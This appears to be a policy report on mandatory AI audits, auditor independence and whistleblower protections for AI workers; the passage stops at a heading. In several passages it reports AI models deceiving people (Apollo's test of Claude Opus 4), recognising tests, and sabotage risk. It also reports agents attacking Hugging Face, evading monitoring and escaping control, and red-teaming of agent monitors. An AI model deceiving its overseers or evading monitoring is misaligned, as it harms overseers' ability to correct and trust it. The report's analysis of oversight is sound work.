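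Research suggests that the inspections helped. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those whose governments blocked it. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after the inspections began, a sign that they trusted the figures more. Both results concern ordinary audits, however, and Brundage and colleagues conclude from cases in several countries that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

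They nonetheless propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also serve some of the purpose of Gujarat's re-checks by reviewing the auditor's evidence. The financial board can inspect only a sample of audits, but an AI board covering five developers could examine every audit.

### Five ways to choose and pay an AI auditor

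Proposals for AI differ mainly in who picks the auditor and where the money comes from.

| Model | Who chooses | Who pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | Developer | Developer | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Assigned auditor | Regulator or lottery | Levy or common fund | Gujarat's pollution audits |
| Licensed verification body | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | The proposed FRONTIER Act |
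| Industry standards body | The body itself | Fees from the industry | US supervision of stockbrokers |
| Government examiner | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | US supervision of large banks |

If developers hire their own auditors, audits can start at once without a new institution, and the company that creates the risk pays for them. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay for the work directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better and that neither is yet available. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has a commercial relationship to protect as well as an evaluation contract, much as Andersen did. It is unclear whether such a relationship would disqualify an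 auditor in Illinois.

Assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a common fund addresses the conflict of interest most directly. Even a levy of 0.1% would raise $20 million from a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, twice the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing centre. But somebody must run the fund, decide which auditors are competent and set a fee that covers hard cases, and developers will lobby that person instead of the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, and by business customers in sensitive industries. They don't recommend any one model because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat study.

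If the government licensed verification organisations, as in the FRONTIER Act, it would need enough experts to judge the verifiers but not enough to examine every model itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI supports the bill. However, a developer could still shop around among the licensed organisations for a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence may not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors falsified 29% of readings even though they could lose their certificates. The threat is even less believable if only two organisations hold licences, because withdrawing one would leave half the market without a verifier.

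In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Similarly, the AI industry would fund the new body and the federal government would oversee it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Reviews of models before release would be voluntary at first, but could later become a condition of sale. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, Rubio-Licht writes. It could pay industry salaries and rewrite its tests faster than a legislature could, and each member would have a reason to want the others examined properly.

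But the members also share an interest in easy tests. Unnamed critics cited by Axios fear *regulatory capture*, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Unlike start-ups, the largest developers already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process. Federal oversight helps only if the overseers are willing to overrule the members. Elon Musk has suggested a more adversarial arrangement, in which American and Chinese developers would test one another's models. Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate them and to learn what they could from the model.

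Government examiners do not depend on the companies they examine for business. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. Bank supervision is a closer model for continuous scrutiny. US regulators assign full-time examiners to the largest banks, where they can demand documents and press for changes throughout the year. An examiner based at an AI developer would have much the same view of the company as an embedded evaluator but would not need its invitation.

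Examiners who stay at one company for a long time may come to see its problems as its managers do, or hope for a job there at several times their government salary. Finding a problem also doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that private evaluators similarly "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find.

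The models can be combined. Based on the Gujarat results, Illinois could start by keeping its private auditors but choosing one for each developer from an approved list, setting the fee and collecting it from the developer. This would require no more auditors than the present law, and developers could no longer replace an auditor who criticized them.

### The supply of competent auditors

Every way of organising audits needs people who understand frontier AI and don't work for a frontier developer. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred such staff in total. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had between 15 and 20, and the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff.

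A rough calculation suggests that this may be enough for a modest system. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. Ten studies of that size at each of five developers would take about 1,400 person-weeks, or about 30 people working for a year. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably provide audits at the lower assurance levels for most developers, but could not meet demand if every developer wanted the highest level.

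The total doesn't show shortages of particular skills. An expert in biological weapons can't stand in for one in computer security, and a developer can hire away either. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do themselves. Anthropic already divides the work this way. Besides METR and Accenture, it uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they assess. Hugging Face has a different conflict of interest, since it distributes models that compete with Anthropic's.

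General consulting firms could quickly increase the supply of auditors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses and testing their safeguards. A firm of Accenture's size has many other clients and could survive losing one developer, while a small non-profit with a single large contract might not. But it has less of a record in judging catastrophic risk, and if it also sells services built on the developer's models, it may have more to lose than the audit contract.

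Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, also evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi (2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*) that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit measures such as how often a model writes insecure software. He has services to sell, but his criticism is fair when applied to tests that grew out of companies' efforts to advertise new models.

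### Disputes over neutrality

The specialists' independence is also in dispute. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading developers. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe.

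These accusations imply opposite biases. Someone with friends at a developer might go easy on it, while someone who already expects a catastrophe might read ambiguous evidence as alarming. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Personal ties can still matter without such funding or an overlap between the board role and the investigation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

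People who defend such moves say that the field has always been small, and they are right that former employees are well placed to judge what a model can do. A strict ban on former employees and their relatives would exclude many of the few hundred people who can do the work, and firms with no such ties may know too little to notice what a developer has left out. Disclosure is a less restrictive remedy, and Illinois requires audit reports to list the participants' conflicts of interest. For the most contested judgements, a regulator could also appoint two auditors with different backgrounds and publish their disagreements, though this would require twice as many of the scarce experts.

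Government evaluators face a different kind of pressure. The US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre.

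Two unnamed former officials said in November that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also lacked a permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months. The government fired the director before him after only days.

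Neither story contains evidence that the White House has changed a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August. While the reports stay secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether anyone has softened them.

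## Would mandatory audits improve safety or only produce paperwork?

An independent and competent auditor can still write a report that changes nothing. Opponents of mandatory audits expect this of most reports. Some also expect audits to mislead the public, slow useful work and shield the largest companies from competition. Experience with existing mandates supports part of their case. Most of the evidence against it comes from reviews that AI developers invited.

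### Auditing without an agreed standard

TechNet objected in Illinois that, without national standards, auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Supporters of outside assessment concede that the standards are missing. When Anthropic hired Accenture in September 2026, it wrote that there are "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Bommasani and colleagues recommend independent verification but also note that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science.

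Even a standard that a developer wrote for itself can leave room for dispute. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when progress is running, or will soon run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic, read the public version and concluded that the company had already met it. Whether it has could depend on the measure used. METR's main estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure drops to 1.4 if the calculation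 includes other companies' models.

The problem is smaller for a mainly procedural audit like Illinois's, and audits can be required before standards exist. US law made audits compulsory for listed companies in the 1930s, but the accounting profession didn't adopt its first generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. However, accountants already shared centuries of bookkeeping practice. Until AI auditors have something similar, they can at least publish their results under more than one reasonable measure, as METR did.

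### False reassurance

A weak audit may do more harm than no audit if it makes people less careful. In 2022 the policy researchers Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of *audit-washing*, in which a company uses a shallow audit to look responsible. A hospital may cut back its own tests after reading that a developer "passed its safety audit", even if the auditor checked only whether the developer followed its own framework.

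Good results can also mislead the people who produce them. Anthropic once obtained a score that made its models look free of bias, then discovered that the models had not been answering the questions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes Dario Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff for that role, and that it has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Gyges considers presenting METR as a real check so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid oversight. The lack of authority is a reason to have a mandate, since a company cannot send away an auditor whom the law requires it to admit, but a mandate would not make METR larger or loosen its social ties to Anthropic's staff.

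Auditors can reduce false reassurance by grading the evidence separately from the conclusion. METR did this in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the claim but found that Anthropic's report did not establish it. It based its agreement on its own tests and on the lack of any public sign, after months of use, that the model could automate a key field. If METR had published only a single verdict, readers would have seen just the agreement. Illinois's audit reports will contain a verdict and the details behind it, but the public may remember only the verdict.

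### Audits that arrive late

Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading "within days or weeks" because developers change their systems constantly. For example, Anthropic gave METR private evidence for the May review on March 6, and METR published nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's updated review states that its conclusions do not apply to that model. In November, METR published its opinion on the risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15, about sixteen weeks earlier, and an annual audit could lag even further.

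But some findings stay valid for a long time. If a company skipped a promised test in March, that is still true in December, and expecting an auditor to find out may deter the company from skipping it. A company's chain of command also changes less often than its models. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose three kinds of review: a deep periodic assessment of matters such as governance and safety culture, a further review after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Illinois requires only the periodic audit. The objection is a strong reason not to rely on that audit to judge whether the newest model is safe, but it does little to weaken the case for using the audit to check a company's conduct over the past year.

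### Cost, delay and the advantage of size

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the bill would burden start-ups most. The Chamber of Progress complained of paperwork when it opposed SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the burden is real and call harmonisation between states "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers".

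Nobody yet knows what a frontier audit will cost. METR's 28 person-weeks at Anthropic would cost roughly $215,000 in labour, at an assumed $400,000 a year per person. At the other extreme, Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest an average of at least $200 million a year, though much of that will go towards building a new line of work. The developer's own staff must also help. Anthropic has said that an early collaboration with METR took up a good deal of its scientists' and engineers' time, and a safety team can least spare these people.

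Delaying a model's release could cost a developer more than the audit fees. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. Waiting the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests for outside evaluation would postpone about $280 million in revenue, unless the evaluators worked alongside the company's own testers. Illinois, by contrast, lets developers release a model without waiting for the auditor.

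The $500 million revenue threshold spares start-ups, but a fixed cost still favours the biggest companies above it. A $5 million audit would take 1% of revenue from a developer that had just crossed the threshold, but 0.025% from one that earned $20 billion. A state could correct this with fees that rise with revenue. Audits may also help newcomers, though this benefit is speculative, unlike the cost. A bank or hospital has more use for an outside opinion on an unknown developer than on a famous one.

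### Fixing immature methods in law

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a dilemma for legislators. Acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. They favour California's approach, in which developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and officials verify it. They add that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic.)

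Delaying mandatory audits also has drawbacks. ARI, an advocacy group that supports audits, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without compulsory outside verification, officials may enforce California's law only in fairly egregious cases. Bommasani and colleagues observe that early choices about a technology tend to persist. That is a reason to avoid writing a poor test into law, but also to start before developers settle into habits that nobody checks.

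A legislature can limit the danger by putting the audit requirement in the statute and leaving the methods to a body that can revise them. New York City instead wrote a particular calculation into its rules for hiring software. A legislature can also build the auditing profession before it requires audits. A researcher told CIO Dive that California's new framework for assessors was the first step towards a system with more required audits.

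### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest existing test of mandatory AI audits. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year for race and gender bias, post the results and notify applicants.

The auditor mainly compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 40/50, or 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool scores 0.4 to post that number and keep using the tool. The employer may still face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

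Six months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), searching as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the reports that existed were often hard to find.

The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool. Others could decide for themselves that the law did not cover theirs, because the city's rules apply only when the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer that tells its recruiters to give a score the same weight as an interview may be exempt. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider who finds no audit cannot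 tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it.

The audits that employers published also gave an incomplete picture. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the law lets auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also lets them leave out some historical data if they disclose the choice. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected all 44 audit reports they could find by November 2024. They note that critics, including some of the auditors, do not regard such audits as complete evaluations of the tools. The audit does not measure outcomes for applicants with a disability, so it could report a good impact ratio for women even if the tool rejects most disabled applicants.

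The city also enforced the law poorly. The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the city's inspectors had found one case of possible non-compliance and the state's reviewers found 17. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Complaints were a poor basis for enforcement in any case, because applicants often did not know that software had screened them when an employer disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

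Local Law 144 is strong evidence that an audit mandate can produce very little of anything, including paperwork. Its worst fault is that outsiders can't tell which of New York's thousands of employers use the software it covers. That would matter less for frontier AI, where the few large developers are well known. The law's lack of a pass mark matters more, because Illinois's law has none either.

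### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act tries to make companies respond to their audits. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the platform has one month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify refusing them. Large accounting firms did most of the first audits, and the platforms published the reports in late 2024.

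The Act's hardest duty, which resembles the one facing AI developers, is to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children. The Act gives no measure of how much reduction is enough. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but needs a benchmark to judge whether the platform did enough to protect children. Without an official benchmark, the auditor is likely to rely on the platform's own account of its aims. The duty to answer recommendations is therefore only as useful as the recommendations. The Act partly addresses the problem of speed by requiring platforms to reassess their risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

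### Outside reviews that changed something

The clearest successes have come from narrow tests. In 2026 David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He found several new vulnerabilities, none of which seriously undermined the main claims in the company's risk report, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. In 2025 the US government's testing centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. In each case, someone with the right skills looked for a specific fault, and the developer could confirm and fix it quickly.

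One outside test came close to affecting a release decision. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic, because it deceived people so often when deception was useful. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic was still training the model and had noticed similar faults itself, so Apollo's advice may have made little difference.

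METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest evidence of what changes when outsiders read a developer's argument. The first was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where *sabotage* means actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic largely agreed with that review and with one by its own internal critics, and saw many ways to improve its report and safeguards. But it published the report unchanged because it considered the subject urgent.

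The next review changed the text more. Anthropic sent METR a draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One significant objection was that Anthropic had traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning (training by reward), although earlier stages of training might also produce them. The other was that Anthropic had not specified clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, so nobody could test the claim that the model lacked them.

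METR had other objections that the revision did not resolve. It doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal bad behaviour in a model that could recognise a test. It also thought Anthropic relied too heavily on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 first answered that it already could or probably could within three months. Anthropic said all five reversed their answers after it contacted them.

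Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR found in its May review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement and dropped the objection from its updated review. A more serious flaw remained in the survey's design, because the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". All 16 could have chosen it even if each thought the chance was 49%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

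These corrections made Anthropic's argument more honest and easier to test, but they did not change its conclusion. METR agreed both times that the risk was very low, and each review appeared after the model was already on sale. METR also advised Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it. That would have strengthened a safeguard, but Anthropic was not obliged to do it.

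The November study changed the minds of outside experts. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. A review that only produced paperwork would probably not have changed the reviewers' minds, but it is not clear that Anthropic did anything differently as a result.

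All of these cases are weak evidence about compulsory audits, because the developers agreed to be reviewed. A company that invites critics is probably more willing than most to listen, and in the spring reviews Anthropic could have vetoed publication. An unwilling company might answer each question as narrowly as the law allowed. But voluntary review covers only what a company chooses to expose. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed parts of the August report under its own arrangements with Anthropic.

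### When an audit is more than a document

The evidence points to four conditions, and Illinois's law meets only the first of them well.

| Condition | Evidence | Illinois's law |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can tell who needs an audit | In New York City, a missing report could mean a violation or an exemption | Thresholds for revenue and computing power clearly cover the largest developers |
| The company must answer the findings | Anthropic revised its report when METR listed specific objections | Auditors may recommend improvements, but a critical report brings no automatic penalty |
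| The auditor arrives while the company can still act | METR reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 after its release | The audit is annual and need not come before a release |
| Somebody checks the checkers | State reviewers found 17 possible violations where the city had found one | State offices are entitled only to a redacted report |

A duty to respond to the auditor's recommendations would be the easiest to add. Illinois could copy the European rule and give a developer one month to accept each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. In the biological-weapons example, the auditor might recommend repeating the test on the final version of the model, and the company might reply that three more weeks of training had not changed the model's abilities. The next auditor could ask for the evidence behind that reply, and an engineer who had seen contrary results could challenge a specific public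 statement.

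## Which disclosures by AI employees does the law protect?

Whether that engineer could speak up safely depends on their job, where they work and whom they tell. Most laws that apply to AI developers protect an employee who tells an official that the company broke a rule. Fewer protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule. California, where most of the largest developers have their headquarters, extends that protection to only a small part of their staff.

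To compare the laws, suppose three people who work for a large, publicly traded developer each learn two facts. The company skipped the biological-weapons test that it promised, in its framework, to run on every new model. It is also running an unreleased model for weeks with most of the monitoring switched off, to see what the model does. The framework permits this experiment, no law forbids it, and the company has said nothing about it publicly. All three people have good reason to fear that the model could escape the company's control.

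An AI developer's staff might include a safety evaluator, who tests models for dangerous abilities, and a training engineer, who keeps training runs going and has no safety duties. The developer might also hire a self-employed contractor who fixes software for both teams from a home office and has several other clients.

### California's two rules

SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in September 2025, has protected *covered employees* since January 1, 2026. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute lists four kinds of incident:

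- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or tampering with them, that causes death, injury or property damage;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke this.

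A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no violation. The evaluator can therefore report the experiment as well as the skipped test, provided the experiment could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The evaluator needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation or such a danger, so an evaluator who is honestly mistaken is still protected if the evidence justified the concern.

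The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. This list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers report critical safety incidents to that office and members of the public may do so too. It also omits journalists, outside auditors and the embedded evaluators who now work at Anthropic. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) adds that the statute leaves unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

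An older rule, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects everyone else. According to METR's guide to the frontier AI laws, it covers all employees based in California who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke a state or federal statute. They may report this to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so skipping the promised test violates a state statute, and the training engineer can report it. SB 53 preserves this right for employees who are not covered employees. But section 1102.5 does not protect the engineer for reporting the experiment, because the experiment violates no law.

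The contractor probably has neither protection. Who counts as an employee is uncertain, though, because California defines the term broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers of one worker. National Law Review's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) therefore suggests that developers make sure their contractors and service providers also follow the rules. A contractor who worked at the developer's offices under its daily direction would have a much better claim than the one in the example.

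SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. That would not have outlawed all of OpenAI's old exit agreement. A clause that stopped a safety evaluator from writing to the attorney general would now be illegal, but SB 53 does not address a clause against criticising the company in a newspaper.

### Illinois's narrow rule and its broad one

Section 20 of Illinois's SB 315 copies California's covered-employee rule almost word for word and adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of disclosures. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). However, the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly gives employees no right to sue under the Act and does not list retaliation as a finable violation. An evaluator who lost their job over a disclosure would most likely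 have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

That Act is broader. Since the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* took effect in January 2025, it has protected any employee who believes in good faith that a practice breaks a state or federal law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The danger does not have to threaten 50 people. The employee may tell a government agency, a supervisor, a senior officer or a board member, and may sue if the employer retaliates. An engineer in Chicago could therefore report both the skipped test and the experiment.

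SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Illinois Whistleblower Act that forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for disclosing "in good faith any violation" of the AI law, or for threatening to. The sentence doesn't specify a recipient, and METR suggests that it may therefore protect disclosures to the press or the public. On that reading, it would also protect disclosures to the company's auditor, which section 20 does not. No court has yet interpreted the sentence. A court might refuse to apply it to an employee who turned out to be wrong, because it mentions only a violation, while the neighbouring clauses protect an employee who *believes* that the employer broke the law.

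The duty to follow a framework begins only in 2028, so skipping the promised test in 2027 will not in itself violate SB 315, but a developer would violate it by falsely claiming in public to have run the test.

Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act* explains that the Whistleblower Act counts contractors as employees unless they are free from the company's control, work outside its usual business or away from its premises, and have an established trade of their own. The contractor in the example probably meets all three conditions and so has no protection. A contractor who sits among the developer's engineers and takes instructions from its managers would fail at least one, so the Act would protect them.

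### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, does not protect employees who report safety concerns. An earlier version protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported such concerns to the developer or the attorney general. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the March 2026 amendments removed this section, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says an earlier amendment did. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has ten sections, none of them on whistleblowers, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the lack of whistleblower protection among the main differences from California's law.

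New York's strong general law reduces the effect of the deletion. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, broadened from January 2022, protects employees, former employees and many individual contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In most cases they must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. Once the RAISE Act makes following the framework a legal duty, all three people in the example could report both facts in New York. The state will then protect a wider range of AI workers than California does.

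### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The Directive covers employees, former employees, the self-employed, trainees and people who work for a company's contractors. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. They may report to the company or directly to the authorities. They may go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

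Whistleblower protection took effect later than the duties it supports. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the AI Act since August 2, 2025. That November, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them, opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. But under the Act's timetable, Article 87 applied only from August 2, 2026, the same day the office gained its enforcement powers. For about eight months, people could use the tool to report breaches of the Act without the Directive's protection.

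The developer in the example would probably breach the AI Act by skipping the test, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. It is harder to show that the experiment breaches the Act because, as METR points out, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The Directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules as a breach, even if it complies with their letter. An employee could argue that the experiment qualifies on that basis, but relying on this argument would be risky.

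Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice made a broader promise not to retaliate against employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks, whether or not anybody broke the law. But the Code is voluntary, and a dismissed employee probably could not enforce it in court.

Geography is the main limit on European protection. According to METR, employees can rely on the Directive if EU law governs their contracts. An engineer in San Francisco can report through the AI Office's tool, but SB 53 would not protect that report, even if the engineer were a covered employee, because the office is neither California's attorney general nor a US federal authority. It is unclear whether section 1102.5 covers reports to a foreign agency.

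### What developers must do inside the company

California and Illinois also require large frontier developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report concerns to the company anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

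A company needs something like a numbered mailbox to send updates to an anonymous employee. Neither law sets a deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send the same "still under review" message for a year. The quarterly reports may have more effect, because a director who received three reports about skipped tests cannot easily claim after an accident that nobody mentioned the problem.

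The laws set different standards for using the channel and for protection against retaliation. An employee may use the channel if they believe *in good faith* that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they had *reasonable cause*. An evaluator with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore report it anonymously but lack the special protection if a manager identified them, which might happen quickly in a small team.

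All frontier developers, including those too small to need an anonymous channel, must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either keep a notice posted in the workplace and send an equivalent to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. Signatories of the EU's Code also promise to inform workers about their whistleblower policies every year. A company that chooses yearly notices in California or Illinois must effectively keep a list of the people it considers covered. An engineer who never receives a notice can guess that the company doesn't consider them covered, though a court could disagree.

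Starting on January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with names removed. The reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. Illinois evidently meant to exempt them too, but its Act refers to employee reports "made under Section 30", which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of Section 20. Until legislators correct the error, an employee in Illinois cannot be certain that a report will stay out of public records.

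### Federal securities law

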